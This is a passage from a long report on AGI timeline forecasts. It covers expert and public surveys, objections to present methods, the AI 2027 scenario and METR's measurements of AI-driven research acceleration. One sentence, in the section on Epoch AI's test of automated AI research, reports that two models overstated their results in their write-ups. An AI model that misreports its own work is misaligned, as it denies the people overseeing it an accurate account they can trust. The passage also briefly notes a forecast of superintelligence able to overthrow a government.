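A different group forecast AI scores on similar tests much more accurately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, mostly recruited on social media and through a newsletter about AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for a test of machine-learning research was also almost exactly right. They overestimated the score on one programming test by 7 points and underestimated that on a cybersecurity test by 20. Half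 of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than researchers in general did.

Even this optimistic group expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

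Among the 421 people in Epoch AI's comparison, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The comparison therefore does not support the conclusion that people who expect AGI soon understand AI better. Someone can predict next year's test scores well and still believe that the tests have little to do with replacing a lawyer or a plumber.

The time-horizon result is the most useful one for judging LEAP's AGI date of 2050. The experts gave their 3.4-hour forecast for the end of 2026 in the same survey as their AGI dates. Before that survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, 18 minutes short of the forecast with almost eight months to go. By then the experts had seen a year of faster progress than they had predicted, yet their new forecast was still cautious. They may have been too cautious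 about AGI as well, though it is hard to say by how many years.

### Insiders and outsiders

Employees of the leading companies are only a small part of LEAP, but a survey by Anthropic shows how different their expectations are from the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of the company's staff with those of US adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public answered in August 2026.

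| Expectation | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | Over half | 5% |

The first row covers all US adults and the other two cover US workers. In September, the polling company Morning Consult repeated the question about a Nobel-level discovery, and the public figure had risen to 44%.

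Many Americans do manual or service work, which AI is less able to take over, so some of the gap in the second row reflects different jobs. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that Americans in computing, engineering and science expect AI to be able to do 33% of their work, and those who use it regularly expect 40%. Comparing Anthropic's staff with these regular users instead of the average worker therefore narrows the gap by only about a quarter.

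The two groups mostly agree about what AI can do today. About a quarter of each think a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access explained the gap, the groups should also disagree about the present. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the insider's advantage, but employees may know more about how fast AI is improving than about how capable it is now. Staff who have tried several unreleased models in a row have seen a trend that outsiders see only later and in less detail.

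There are also reasons to doubt the views of Anthropic's employees. The company's value depends on what people expect of future AI, and someone who doubted the technology would be less likely to take a job there. Their daily experience may be a poor guide to other workplaces. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*.

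Company leaders, who share these incentives, have recently made better forecasts than many people assume. Todd found that they had been only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Some forecasts were worse. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

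People who work on AI safety are also insiders, but most have no AI product to sell. In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders working on threats to humanity's survival, gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The median answer was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. AGI here meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. Several respondents said they gave later dates because the definition included physical work. Even so, the median was about 25 years earlier than the LEAP experts' overall date for a 50% chance.

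These people have thought about the question for longer than most LEAP members, but they are a heavily selected group. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to make a career of preparing for it, and the organisers chose whom to invite. Many attendees also know one another and read the same arguments, so their 59 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 59 independent ones. LEAP's experts come from a wider range of fields and were not selected for believing that AGI is close, so their median is a better summary of informed opinion. That does not make the median more accurate, and so far the panel's errors on AI's abilities have mostly been in the direction the insiders would have predicted.

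One of the disagreements should be settled soon. Nine in ten Anthropic employees expect AI to be able to carry out a scientific study on its own by 2027, but only 38% of US adults agree.

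## The AAAI survey of 2025 and the dispute over whether present methods can reach AGI

AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute asked people when AGI would arrive. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published survey results on whether the field's present methods could produce AGI at all. About 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to do so.

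Sceptics often cite this figure, but it doesn't mean that three-quarters of researchers thought AGI was impossible, or even far away.

### Who answered, and what AAAI asked

AAAI (2025) is a study of the future of AI research by 24 experienced researchers. It included a survey, which 475 people answered. Two-thirds of them worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

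Respondents chose which of the study's 17 themes to answer questions about, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share for AGI fell within that range, roughly 150 to 260 people answered the AGI questions, and roughly 110 to 200 of them were in the sceptical majority.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the finding as one about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The question covered all current approaches, which makes the answer more sceptical than the headline version, but it was only about scaling them up. Someone who expects researchers to keep inventing new methods could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2035. The result is therefore compatible with the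 AI Impacts survey of 2023, which gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance by 2047, since few people would expect AI methods to stay the same for 24 years.

It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. AAAI ran the study between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, as companies were starting to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One respondent might have seen these models as further scaling of current approaches and another as a new approach.

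*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found similar doubts, with only 27% of the AI experts surveyed agreeing that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, while academics and engineers averaged about 2.3 to 2.4. As with the safety leaders' early dates, this gap may partly reflect who chooses to work on safety.

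AAAI also asked whether AGI should be the field's aim. Given a choice, 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. Yet 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems. On ownership, 82% thought that AGI developed by private companies should be publicly owned.

The survey's other much-quoted result is that 79% rejected the statement that the perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, takes this to mean that people overrate AI. That is probably right, since 74% of those who answered also thought hype was driving the direction of research. But people who thought the public underrated AI would also have rejected the statement, and only 36% of the sample answered this set of questions.

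### Three objections with different consequences

People can doubt that present methods will reach AGI for different reasons, and each reason affects a forecast differently. If AGI is impossible, its probability stays at zero however long people work on it. If it needs a new idea, the date depends on when somebody has the idea. If the term is badly defined, nobody can sensibly give a date until they choose a definition.

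AGI could be near even if it requires a new idea. Suppose a single idea is missing and researchers have a 10% chance of finding it each year. They would have a better than even chance of finding it within seven years. If they needed three such ideas, and could look for each only after finding the one before, it would take about a quarter of a century to have the same chance of finding all three. The timing therefore depends heavily on how many ideas are missing, which AAAI did not ask about.

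### Abilities that present systems may lack

Early in 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. LeCun thinks such an AI needs a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets it predict the results of an action before taking it. He doubts that text can supply one. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of early 2024 were trained on. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI adds that text leaves out the common sense that writers assume their readers share, and that a system that only watches the world cannot learn how to act in it.

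One reply is that people who are blind from birth develop normal intelligence without any of that visual data, so the amount of such data cannot be decisive. Developers also train models on images and video, and let them act by writing programs and testing whether they run. Even the AAAI chapter does not consider a body strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect, and it finds no intrinsic obstacle to building robots with human-level abilities. LeCun's objection is strongest against forecasts of HLMI, which includes physical work, and weaker against definitions of AGI that cover only desk work.

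LeCun has also made a mathematical argument. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of introducing a mistake that ruins the answer, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is right is

*P*(right) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

With a 1% error rate per piece, an answer of 100 pieces is right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 pieces is almost never right. The weakness of this argument is that it assumes mistakes are final. If the model corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.01%, and the answer of 1,000 pieces is right about 90% of the time. By 2026 AI was completing software tasks that take skilled people hours, which would be very hard to explain if models could not recover from their mistakes.

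Learning from experience is a harder problem to solve. A new employee improves over months in a job, but developers normally freeze a language model's internal settings before releasing it. After that, the model can use only what it learned in training and the documents and notes in its input. Companies partly get round this by letting models keep notes and training new versions every few months. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferences, but they are probably a poor substitute for practice in work that people learn by doing and cannot easily put into words.

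The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, the technology behind language models, perform poorly on cases unlike those in their training data. He wants to combine them with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Many of AAAI's respondents agreed that symbolic AI is needed. When asked what share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, 62% of those who answered said at least half.

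The best reply to Marcus is that neural networks have gained many of the abilities that sceptics thought would need a different method. This reply is incomplete, because a model that runs its own programs or checks a proof with separate software is arguably already the kind of hybrid he recommends. Both he and his critics could cite such a system as evidence.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the AAAI study, has a more technical objection. He told Live Science that present methods train enormous feedforward circuits, in which information passes from input to output without looping back. These circuits represent many concepts inefficiently, he said, so they need huge amounts of data and still end up with gaps. In Go, for example, ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman programs by exploiting their blind spots.

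Reasoning models weaken the first part of this argument. Each step a model writes becomes input for the next, so the system loops even though the circuit inside it does not. The Go example is harder to dismiss, because it shows that a system can beat every champion in normal play and still have a gap that an amateur can exploit. How much such gaps matter depends on the definition of AGI. The LEAP panel's definition allows some, because it requires success on 90% of useful non-physical tasks, whereas HLMI must manage every task.

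### A proof that learning is intractable

The most ambitious argument against building AGI by machine learning is mathematical. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method. She needs a program of limited length that does slightly better than chance at responding to situations as a person might. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this task is intractable, meaning that its computing time grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic computer could finish.

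Their proof links the engineer's task to an older puzzle. Someone receives a collection of questions and answers, and has to decide which of two descriptions fits it:

- A short program produces every answer correctly.
- No short program can predict the answers better than chance.

Computer scientists have shown that this puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that they believe have none. Suppose the engineer had a fast way to learn human-like behaviour. She could feed the puzzle's questions and answers into it as if they were situations and human responses. If it found a program that beat chance, the first description would be true, and if it failed, the second would be. Her method would solve the puzzle quickly, so such a method probably cannot exist.

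In a reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy disputes the step in the proof where the puzzle's data stand in for human behaviour. Those data can be anything, including answers as scrambled as a coded message. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every possible set of data, but an engineer only needs one that works on the data people actually produce. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof, which are defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the patterns that a particular learning system is built to favour.

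This seems a decisive objection to the proof as it stands. Problems that are intractable in general are often manageable in the cases that matter. SAT, the best-known NP-hard problem, is the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. AAAI lists software that solves it among the field's practical successes because engineers use it to verify computer hardware. If learning from arbitrary data were the right model, the argument would also rule out machines learning to translate French or recognise faces, and they do both.

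Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly reply that nobody has proved human behaviour to be one of the easy cases, but that leaves the question open. Their argument also doesn't rule out AGI in principle, because it concerns only machines that learn intelligence from data, and AGI might come about in another way.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the search for a date is misguided. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, whose explosion in 1945 left nobody present in doubt that it worked. They expect no comparable moment for AGI, because no level of ability would transform the economy until businesses had learned to use it, which could take decades. Most forecasts, though, concern AI's abilities rather than its economic effects.

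By September 2026, people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, spoke openly of its arrival in the days around the release of the model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. "Most" could mean most kinds of job or the work that accounts for most of the money people earn, and the definition leaves unclear whether physical work counts.

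In *Position: Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-star Goal of AI Research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) worry about how the term "AGI" affects research. They argue that it creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things, and lets developers put off deciding what a system is for. They want researchers to name specific goals and pursue several of them by different methods.

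Defenders of AGI forecasts can reply that forecasters can ask a precise question even though the term is vague. People could argue about borderline cases under the LEAP panel's definition and still agree that it covers a cheap system that does every desk job better than the best professionals. A loosely defined goal can also be productive. The chapter on perception criticizes 70 years of AI hype but acknowledges that the field delivered important new technologies throughout.

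### What AI could and could not invent in 2026

Some of the evidence behind the scepticism of 2025 was soon out of date. Live Science reported that respondents had cited stagnating test scores and the fact that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had not appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and was on GPT-6 a year later. In 2026 AI also solved some problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations, so the solutions must have contained ideas that people had missed. Sceptics had doubted that language models could discover anything new.

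However, mathematics suits AI unusually well. AI research is a better test of the claim that AGI needs a new idea, because the missing idea would presumably be about how to build AI.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published such a test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Two models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

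The comparison was a little unfair to the models because Epoch AI measured them against an idea that had already succeeded, and human researchers also have many ideas that fail. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched the method either. The sample was also small, with two models working on one problem.

An earlier test gave a similar result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, describes two case studies from 2026. The researchers gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then asked the paper's authors to grade the work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

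A computer's ability to check the work can't fully explain the contrast with mathematics, because Epoch AI's task also produced a score. Speed and cost probably matter too. A computer can check a step in a proof in seconds, while each training experiment takes time and money, so a model gets far fewer chances to learn from failure. A good researcher needs to judge which experiments are worth running, and the models in these tests seem to have had too little of that judgment.

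If models keep improving at this kind of work, the need for a new idea will become a weaker reason to expect AGI to arrive late, because AI could help find the idea. For now, the evidence suggests that people would still have to supply most of it.

### The Cybernews poll

A small Cybernews poll from October 2026, after the year's results in mathematics had begun to appear, shows how some researchers combined these views. The news site questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained to do. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the answers.

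| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| AGI will arrive within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| AGI will arrive in three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
| AGI is impossible | 3.9% | 4 |
| AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% | 54 |
| Present methods may be enough | 26.2% | 27 |
| Present methods are enough | 19.4% | 20 |

The first four rows show answers about when AGI will arrive, omitting the later dates. The last three show answers to a separate question about methods.

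These percentages are weak evidence of what the whole field thinks. The 103 respondents chose to answer an online poll, so they are not a random sample, and even with a random sample of that size, the 52.4% could be off by ten points in either direction. The poll also doesn't show that scepticism has fallen since AAAI's 76%, because Cybernews asked a different question and its largest group of respondents was in Europe, while AAAI's was in North America.

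Sixty-eight of the 103 thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. Those numbers add up to 122, so at least 19 people gave both answers. Unless their answers were inconsistent, these people expected the breakthrough within five years.

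## The AI 2027 scenario, its revisions and its critics

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, centres on the possibility that AI could find the missing ideas itself. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and the automated researchers build better successors at increasing speed, a process called an intelligence explosion. The project has since changed its dates several times, first to later years and then, in November 2026, sharply back towards 2027.

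In 2021 the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, described how AI might develop over the following five years. By 2025 his account looked like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write the scenario. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project.

### How the project builds a date

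The forecast starts from the time horizon, which the LEAP panel forecast at 80% success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure for METR and set the success rate at 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

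where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. A horizon of ten hours says nothing about how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes.

The forecasters then have to decide how long the horizon must be before AI can replace programmers. They call this milestone the Automated Coder, the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This decision depends heavily on judgement, because METR's data can show only when the trend will reach a given horizon.

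The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company has reached this milestone when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Getting from the first milestone to the second requires research taste, the project's term for skill at choosing promising ideas and experiments.

Finally, the project models how far automated research speeds itself up. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling of AI's ability takes six months. If each doubling helps researchers enough that the next takes 20% less time, four doublings take about 18 months. Even an endless series would take only 30 months, though real research would meet some limit before then. If ideas instead become so hard to find that each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, despite the extra help, four take about 32 months. A small change in this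 one assumption can therefore determine whether progress accelerates explosively or slows down.

### The dates from April 2025 to November 2026

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fully automated coding | 2027, as the most likely year |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029, Kokotajlo's median |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median |
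| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028, Kokotajlo's median |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027, more likely than not according to every author |

Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The table's rows cover different milestones, so they show the direction of the changes better than their exact size.

The year in the title "AI 2027" was only the most likely single year, though many readers took it as a median forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the rest later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%.

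This confusion affected the coverage of the December 2025 revision. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian story, announced that the end of the world would come later than expected. It also quoted a post on X in which Kokotajlo wrote that his team's estimates were later than 2027 when the scenario came out and were now a little later still. In January the project clarified that it had never been confident of AGI in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. The objection is fair, though the scenario's title and month-by-month narrative were likely to make people remember that year.

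The December dates were later mainly because the project had built a new model, in which AI helped researchers less before it could fully automate coding. Kokotajlo also thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

Then the trend in time horizons steepened. METR had originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* put the recent rate at about tenfold a year after METR revised its task set in early 2026. The faster growth probably contributed to the AI Futures Project's next update, which moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier. Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, moved his by a similar amount. The August update changed the dates only slightly.

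### What moved the forecast in November

The November forecast responds mainly to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They found that scores on Anthropic's internal index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the researchers were confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

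METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the estimate by Lifland and colleagues that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In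 a simple model where the two matter equally,

research speed ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling research speed would therefore take nine times the labour. Cotra gets a range of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration. She then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

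Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That agrees with Cotra's estimate, but it comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The two companies have different models, and researchers may be reluctant to give up colleagues, but the gap between 1.7 and 12 is still a good reason not to rely on either figure.

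Lifland and colleagues applied several methods to the METR estimates. Simple extrapolations put SAR between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They got an earlier date, February 2027, by returning to their own model and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The dates became later when they also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2-fold. This method is weak because such futures were very unlikely under the model. If the model was wrong because it omits something, selecting its most extreme runs will not correct the error. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

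Outsiders cannot check the report properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said publishing it could help competitors speed up their research. Mother Jones also points out that OpenAI, which released more data about itself two weeks later, found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure.

Some of Anthropic's acceleration may have other causes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that much of it came from catching up with the leading models, which is easier than advancing beyond them. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute addresses only part of this explanation, since companies also spend on experiments,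 data and staff. A speed-up due to AI is still likely, but moving a forecast by three years because of it puts a lot of weight on one company's unpublished data.

### One extrapolation, worked through

In November METR also updated its time horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. How long would it take to reach a full working year of 2,000 hours? The number of doublings needed is

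log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2

If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the doublings take about 22 months in total and finish in September 2028. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, they take about 43 months and finish in mid-2030.

Errors in the starting point matter fairly little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, the true doubling time could be different, but this possible bias has not been tested.

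The bigger uncertainty is whether the current rate will last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes that rate partly to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it used only a little of their computing power. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power. The post therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. As of November 2026, METR's figures showed no slowdown.

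### Why a long horizon may not replace a researcher

A model with a one-year horizon at 50% success would still fail at half of its year-long tasks, and someone would have to identify the failures. A software test may reveal a failure at once, but in research the mistake may be a badly chosen question that nobody notices for months.

METR's update included tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, in Epoch AI's study of whether progress had accelerated, the three measures that showed an acceleration were mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have concentrated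 their training.

OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks allow a more direct comparison. The first two rows of this table are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeeded without help. The last two are rough calculations from a METR-style curve drawn through each month's two figures.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
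| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon in October was about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. It was doubling roughly every five months, and if that continued it would reach 2,000 hours near the end of 2030. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents got much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but remained unreliable on short ones.

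This helps explain why people disagree about how fast the same company is automating research. Naam focuses on time horizons at 80% success, where his own adjusted estimate is also 16 minutes for OpenAI and is nine minutes for Google. He calculates that forecasts based on general ability scores are 33 and 41 times as long as these horizons. Part of the gap comes from whose time METR measures, since an expert who knows a particular codebase may finish a task up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer.

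A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's current rate, so it does not rule out the short forecasts. Naam's stronger point is that reliable performance on real work is improving far more slowly than performance on the benchmark. The 80% figures are the better guide for a company that needs agents it can trust without checking, while the 50% figures are better for one that can cheaply run ten attempts and keep the best.

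The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varied by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggled to plan experiments, and that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

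### Erdil's slower forecast

In his November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median of 2040 for full automation. A 20% chance in a little over two years is about 10% a year, but the chance must then fall to about 4% a year for the total to reach 50% only in 2040. The two milestones are not identical, so this calculation is approximate, but it suggests that Erdil sees two possible paths. Either AI research begins to speed itself up within a few years, or the current rapid progress slows and the remaining work takes much longer.

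Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the main reasons other sceptics have given to expect the slower branch. Research has diminishing returns, so each improvement in AI should bring a smaller speed-up than the last. Experiments also need computing power and money, which automated researchers cannot produce by thinking faster. Garicano and Imas found that each unit of progress has already become more expensive, and their economic model indicates that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

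Kokotajlo and his colleagues respond that, by their calculation, the pace of the past year is enough to produce SAR by about the end of 2027 even if progress stops accelerating. Cotra's estimate already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress. These are good replies to the claim that diminishing returns have already stopped the acceleration. They are weaker against the claim that returns will diminish later, because a year of rapid growth shows little about where the growth will end.

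The economic argument also doesn't establish how strong the diminishing returns are. Even if ideas become harder to find, progress can speed up if AI researchers become more numerous and capable at a still faster rate. In the illustration with doublings, each wait could be 20% shorter or 20% longer than the last, and no public data settle which is closer to the truth.

The debaters also made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, and Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, as well as robots that can fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed. Erdil's predictions are bold compared with most forecasts from a few years ago. In 2025 Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu, who then thought AGI was about three decades away. They were about to launch Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so an earlier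 date would have suited their business better.

### Shared evidence or shared company

Several other forecasters moved to earlier dates in the same few weeks. Lifland's median for SAR went from about 2030 to 2027. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a prominent safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

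As with the safety leaders' similar dates, these people's agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. Patel thanked Thomas Larsen, one of the AI 2027 team, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on hers, and she and Christiano are married. Most of them were also responding to the same METR report, whose key evidence few of them could have seen.

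Patel's reasons were partly different. He had been changing his mind for three months, mostly because of AI's results in mathematics, which anyone could examine. He argues that in AI research, as in mathematics, persistence and wide knowledge can turn up many improvements that people have missed. But he still maintains, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), that models' poor ability to learn on the job makes them less productive, and that it would be naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. His new date depends on AI research being easier to automate than most other jobs.

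Some people in the same circle changed their forecasts less. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also thinks many of them should have updated earlier, because the companies had been describing their own acceleration for months and a report confirming it should not have been such a shock. If he is right, the forecasters' sudden shift in November reflected whom they trust as much as what METR found.

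Forecasts probably moved earlier because the forecasters were seeing the same evidence. Erdil's dates have also become earlier, and so had those of the superforecasters on the LEAP panel by the spring, before the METR report existed. Belonging to the same social circle better explains why so many people settled on 2027 within days of one another.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has predicted AGI around 2028 for well over a decade, so his forecast cannot have come from the METR report or the people discussing it. But many people were predicting AGI when Legg first chose his date, and those whose dates passed without it now get little attention. The fact that his forecast still looks plausible is weak evidence that he knew something the others did not.

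## Babbage's computer and the aeroplane: two machines that took about a century

People have been trying to build something like AGI for about 70 years. Two earlier machines took longer. Charles Babbage, an English mathematician, began designing a general-purpose computer in the mid-1830s, and nobody had a working one until the 1940s. George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner, drew an aircraft with fixed wings in 1799, and the Wright brothers made the first powered flights in 1903.

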